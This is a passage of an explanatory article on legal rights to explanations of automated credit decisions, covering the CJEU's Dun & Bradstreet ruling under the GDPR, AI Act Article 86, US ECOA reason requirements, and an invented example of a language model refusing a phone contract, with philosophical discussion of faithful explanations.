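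Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let CK understand the score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had met its obligation, although the company had provided no new information.

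CK challenged the city's refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which found signs that the company's information was wrong. The score the company had disclosed showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert said CK needed at least the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. For this information to be checkable, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.

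The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required all this. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court had already held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be such a decision if it plays a determining role in what happens next, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc explains in *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). A company that only calculates scores can therefore owe an explanation, even if another company refuses the contract.

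The Court of Justice interpreted Article 15(1)(h) as giving people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The main purpose is to let people respond to the decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand.

The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the real assessment differed from the one disclosed to CK, the company has to explain how it reached the real one, and an explanation of some other calculation is not enough, however easy it is to understand.

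### Formulas, changed data and trade secrets

The Court also ruled that a company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. By this standard, a company that used a language model could not satisfy the GDPR by giving the customer a copy of the model's weights.

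The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used and how. For profiling like CK's, the Court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which is a contrastive explanation. The Court did not say that such an explanation would always be enough, or which changes in the data a company should report.

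Checking the explanation is harder. CK has a separate right to see the personal data and can verify, for example, that the date of birth is correct. But CK cannot tell from a letter whether a different address would have changed the system's result. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped, but the Court did not make it part of the minimum.

A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the authority or court to weigh the interests in each case. An authority that has seen the real calculation can also check the company's explanation against it.

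### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 added another right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be one of the high-risk kinds listed in the Act's Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

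Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so in a case like CK's the GDPR would come first. AlgoSoc sees Article 86 as mainly useful for decisions that are only partly automated. For example, a public body might use an algorithm to choose which people its officials investigate for fraud. The GDPR right often does not cover such a decision, but under Article 86 the public body could still have to explain what the algorithm contributed. AlgoSoc warns that deployers may escape this duty by claiming one of the Act's exceptions, such as the one for systems that perform a narrow procedural task. A credit-scoring company could not use these exceptions, because they do not cover systems that profile people.

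It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules until 2 December 2027. Even after that date, the Act will not cover systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep an old system outside Article 86 for years by not changing its design significantly.

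The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 should contain enough for people to recognise a breach of the law, such as a lack of effective human supervision of the system, and complain about it. BEUC bases this on the Court's reasoning in CK's case, but the Court was interpreting the GDPR and has not yet said whether the same standard applies to Article 86. Complaints would go to national market surveillance authorities, which several countries had not appointed by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

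### Specific reasons in US credit law

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals of credit for much longer. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and two years later gave applicants the right to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal. It cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

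When a lender uses a scoring system, the official commentary on Regulation B suggests finding the main reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, 10 for payment history and 15 for time at the current address, while people who just passed average 24, 30 and 17. The shortfalls are 4, 20 and 2, so payment history is the main reason. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short.

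A language model does not assign points to factors, so a lender that used one would need another way to find the principal reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders that they may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute and still applies.

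| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including some scores | Decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system | Refusals of credit, by people or machines |
| What the person gets | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
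| Status in December 2026 | In force | Formally applicable, but doubtful in practice before December 2027 | In force |

### If a language model had refused the contract

Suppose a phone operator gives each contract application to a language model, which replies "accept" or "refuse" with a short reason. An applicant earns €1,400 a month and has made two late payments in the past year. The model refuses the application and writes that the applicant's income is too low.

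The operator can investigate by changing the income and the number of late payments while keeping everything else the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so the operator runs each version 20 times. The table shows how many of the 20 runs end in acceptance. (The numbers are invented.)

| Monthly income | No late payments | One late payment | Two late payments |
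|---|---|---|---|
| €1,400 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| €1,800 | 20 | 19 | 2 |
| €2,200 | 20 | 20 | 17 |

With these results, the operator could try to give the applicant any of the four kinds of explanation described at the start.

| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might hear | Available today? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Certain attention heads carried the number of late payments to the answer, where certain neurons favoured "refuse" | Only in part, and only with access to the model's internals | Disable those heads and neurons and see whether the model accepts |
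| Contrastive | With one late payment instead of two, the model would probably have accepted you | Yes | Rerun the model with that change |
| Statement of reasons | Your income is too low for this contract | Yes, at once | Assess it as an argument |
| General rule | The model accepts people with at most one late payment or an income of at least €2,200 | Yes, as an approximation | Compare it with the model's decisions on new applications |

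The contrastive explanation is the most useful to this applicant, who can wait until one of the late payments is more than a year old and apply again. It is also true that an income of €2,200 would have made acceptance likely, and an applicant with a better job offer might prefer to know that, but the operator chooses which change to mention.

Repeated runs can also show that chance decided the case. If the model had accepted the unchanged application in 10 of 20 runs, the applicant would most need to know that the same data could easily have led to the opposite result. An explanation that only describes how different data would have changed the result leaves this out.

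The model's stated reason is a weak argument, since €10 is only 0.7 per cent of €1,400. It is also misleading about the cause, because the model accepted people with the same income in all 20 runs when they had no late payments. Income does matter, as an income of €2,200 makes up for two late payments, but a reader would not guess from the stated reason that late payments mattered at all.

The general rule predicts 171 of the 180 results in the first table, or 95 per cent, but the operator wrote it after seeing those results. Every version described the same person, so the rule might fail for people of other ages or in other places. It also can't be relied on for incomes between €1,800 and €2,200, which nobody tried.

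Now suppose someone changes only the applicant's address to a different district, and the model accepts 15 times out of 20. The contrastive explanation about late payments is still true, and so is every number in the table. But both omit the effect of the address, which the applicant would badly want to know about because an address can stand in for ethnic origin. The operator could have missed this without meaning to hide it. If an application has ten details with three possible values each, there are 59,049 combinations. Running each one 20 times would take about 1.2 million runs, so someone has to decide which details to vary.

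A mechanistic explanation could reveal an influence that nobody thought to test, but such explanations are often incomplete, and they can grow long under a strict test, as the one for the closing angle bracket did. An operator that rents its model usually cannot attempt one. Even a complete list of steps would not meet the Court's requirement that an explanation be concise and intelligible, though it might help an expert working for an authority.

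### Reasons, causes and justification

The problem with "your income is too low" is an old one in the philosophy of action. In the 1950s, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that a person's reasons make an action intelligible but are not among its causes. Donald Davidson argued against them in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a clerk might see two late payments in an applicant's file but refuse the applicant out of dislike for their surname. The late payments would make the refusal intelligible, but on Davidson's account they are not why the clerk refused, because they did not cause the refusal.

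Davidson's account concerns people, who have beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model has either. The applicant does not need to settle that question, because either way a letter explaining the refusal is false if it names features of the application that did not change the model's answer.

But Davidson later recognised that causation is not quite enough. In his 1973 example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason. Something similar could happen in the invented case. Two late payments might lead the model to refuse because it has learned to treat them as a sign of future trouble, or because the extra lines make the application look like the fraud reports in its training text. The operator's table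 would be the same either way. Only tests with other wordings, or evidence from inside the model, could show which explanation is right.

Philosophers also distinguish explaining how someone reached a conclusion from justifying the conclusion. If a language model imitates textbooks to write a valid proof that there is no largest prime number, a reader can still check every line and accept the result without knowing anything about the model. The same is true of a sound argument that late payments predict further late payments.

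A claim about why the operator refused an applicant is different, because it describes a particular event. Even a very good argument for refusing does not make it true that the model refused on those grounds. If the operator looked at the file again and found an excellent justification, it could support a new decision but would not explain the original refusal.

The difference matters when the applicant contests the decision. If the model had counted someone else's late payments, the argument from late payments to refusal would be reasonable, but its premise would be false, and only an accurate account of the decision could reveal that. A good justification would also hide the effect of the address. So an applicant who receives a letter written by a language model has to ask both whether its reasons would support a refusal and whether they caused this one.

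### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that nobody should have to explain such systems after the fact. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urged developers to build interpretable models from the start. Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can understand it directly, as they can a short list of rules or a points system.

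Rudin's central objection is that a separate explanation of a complicated model cannot match the model in every case. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is wrong. A points system needs no separate explanation because its calculation shows how it reached the decision.

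Rudin argues that with structured data, such as income and number of late payments, complicated models are often little or no more accurate than interpretable ones, although accuracy is the usual reason given for using them. In one of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to predict reoffending. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain a black-box credit model. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate.

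Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take more work and expertise to build. Zachary Lipton (2018) pointed out that simple types of model are not always easy to understand, since a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree can be as hard to follow as a neural network. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. People who saw a clear model with only two inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at deciding when to follow them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its serious mistakes.

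Alex John London (2019) questioned whether explanations deserve such priority. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials had shown that it did. On this view, carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than understanding how it reaches its answers. This argument is strong when everyone wants the same outcome, as a patient and doctor usually do. It is weaker for CK, because a system that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one person, who needs to know what to dispute.

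Rudin's argument fits the phone contract well, because the relevant data are few and have clear meanings. A language model would have to be considerably better to justify the loss of clarity. The argument is weaker when the application includes free text, such as a letter explaining that a stay in hospital caused the late payments. As a compromise, a language model could extract facts from the letter and a points system could make the decision. The applicant could then check the extracted facts and the sum, but not how the model chose the facts.

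### Useful explanations that mislead

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest that a language model could put technical explanations into plain words, set out arguments for a human decision-maker, or present competing views for a group to discuss. For instance, it could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to a doctor. When a model makes the decision itself, they also want its explanations to help people contest the decision.

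A doctor who reads the arguments for a diagnosis can check them against the patient's test results, so it does not matter whether they produced the model's own opinion. Someone contesting a refusal, however, needs to know what caused it. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so their proposal keeps faithfulness as a requirement and adds another, although they also think that current tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. These tests are easier to defend in cases like the phone contract, where an operator can change one detail of the application at a time.

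The main danger they describe is that explanations can make errors harder to notice, because studies they cite found that people are often persuaded by a model's explanation even when its answer is wrong. A fluent but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. They recommend restricting what the model can write and checking it before anyone relies on it.

The invented applicant shows how this could go wrong. The letter clearly tells them that their income is too low, and if surveyed that day, they might give it full marks for being understandable and helpful. They then take extra shifts and raise their income to €1,800, but the model still accepts only 2 applications in 20.

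Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest better measures, including whether explanations lead to more accurate decisions and fewer harmful ones, but have not yet tried them. Following applicants to their next application would reveal the bad advice about income, but not every misleading explanation. If the letter had instead mentioned the late payments, the applicant could have waited for one to drop out of the record and then got the contract. They would have had good reason to call the explanation useful, and would never have learned that someone in another district with the same record would probably have been accepted the first time.
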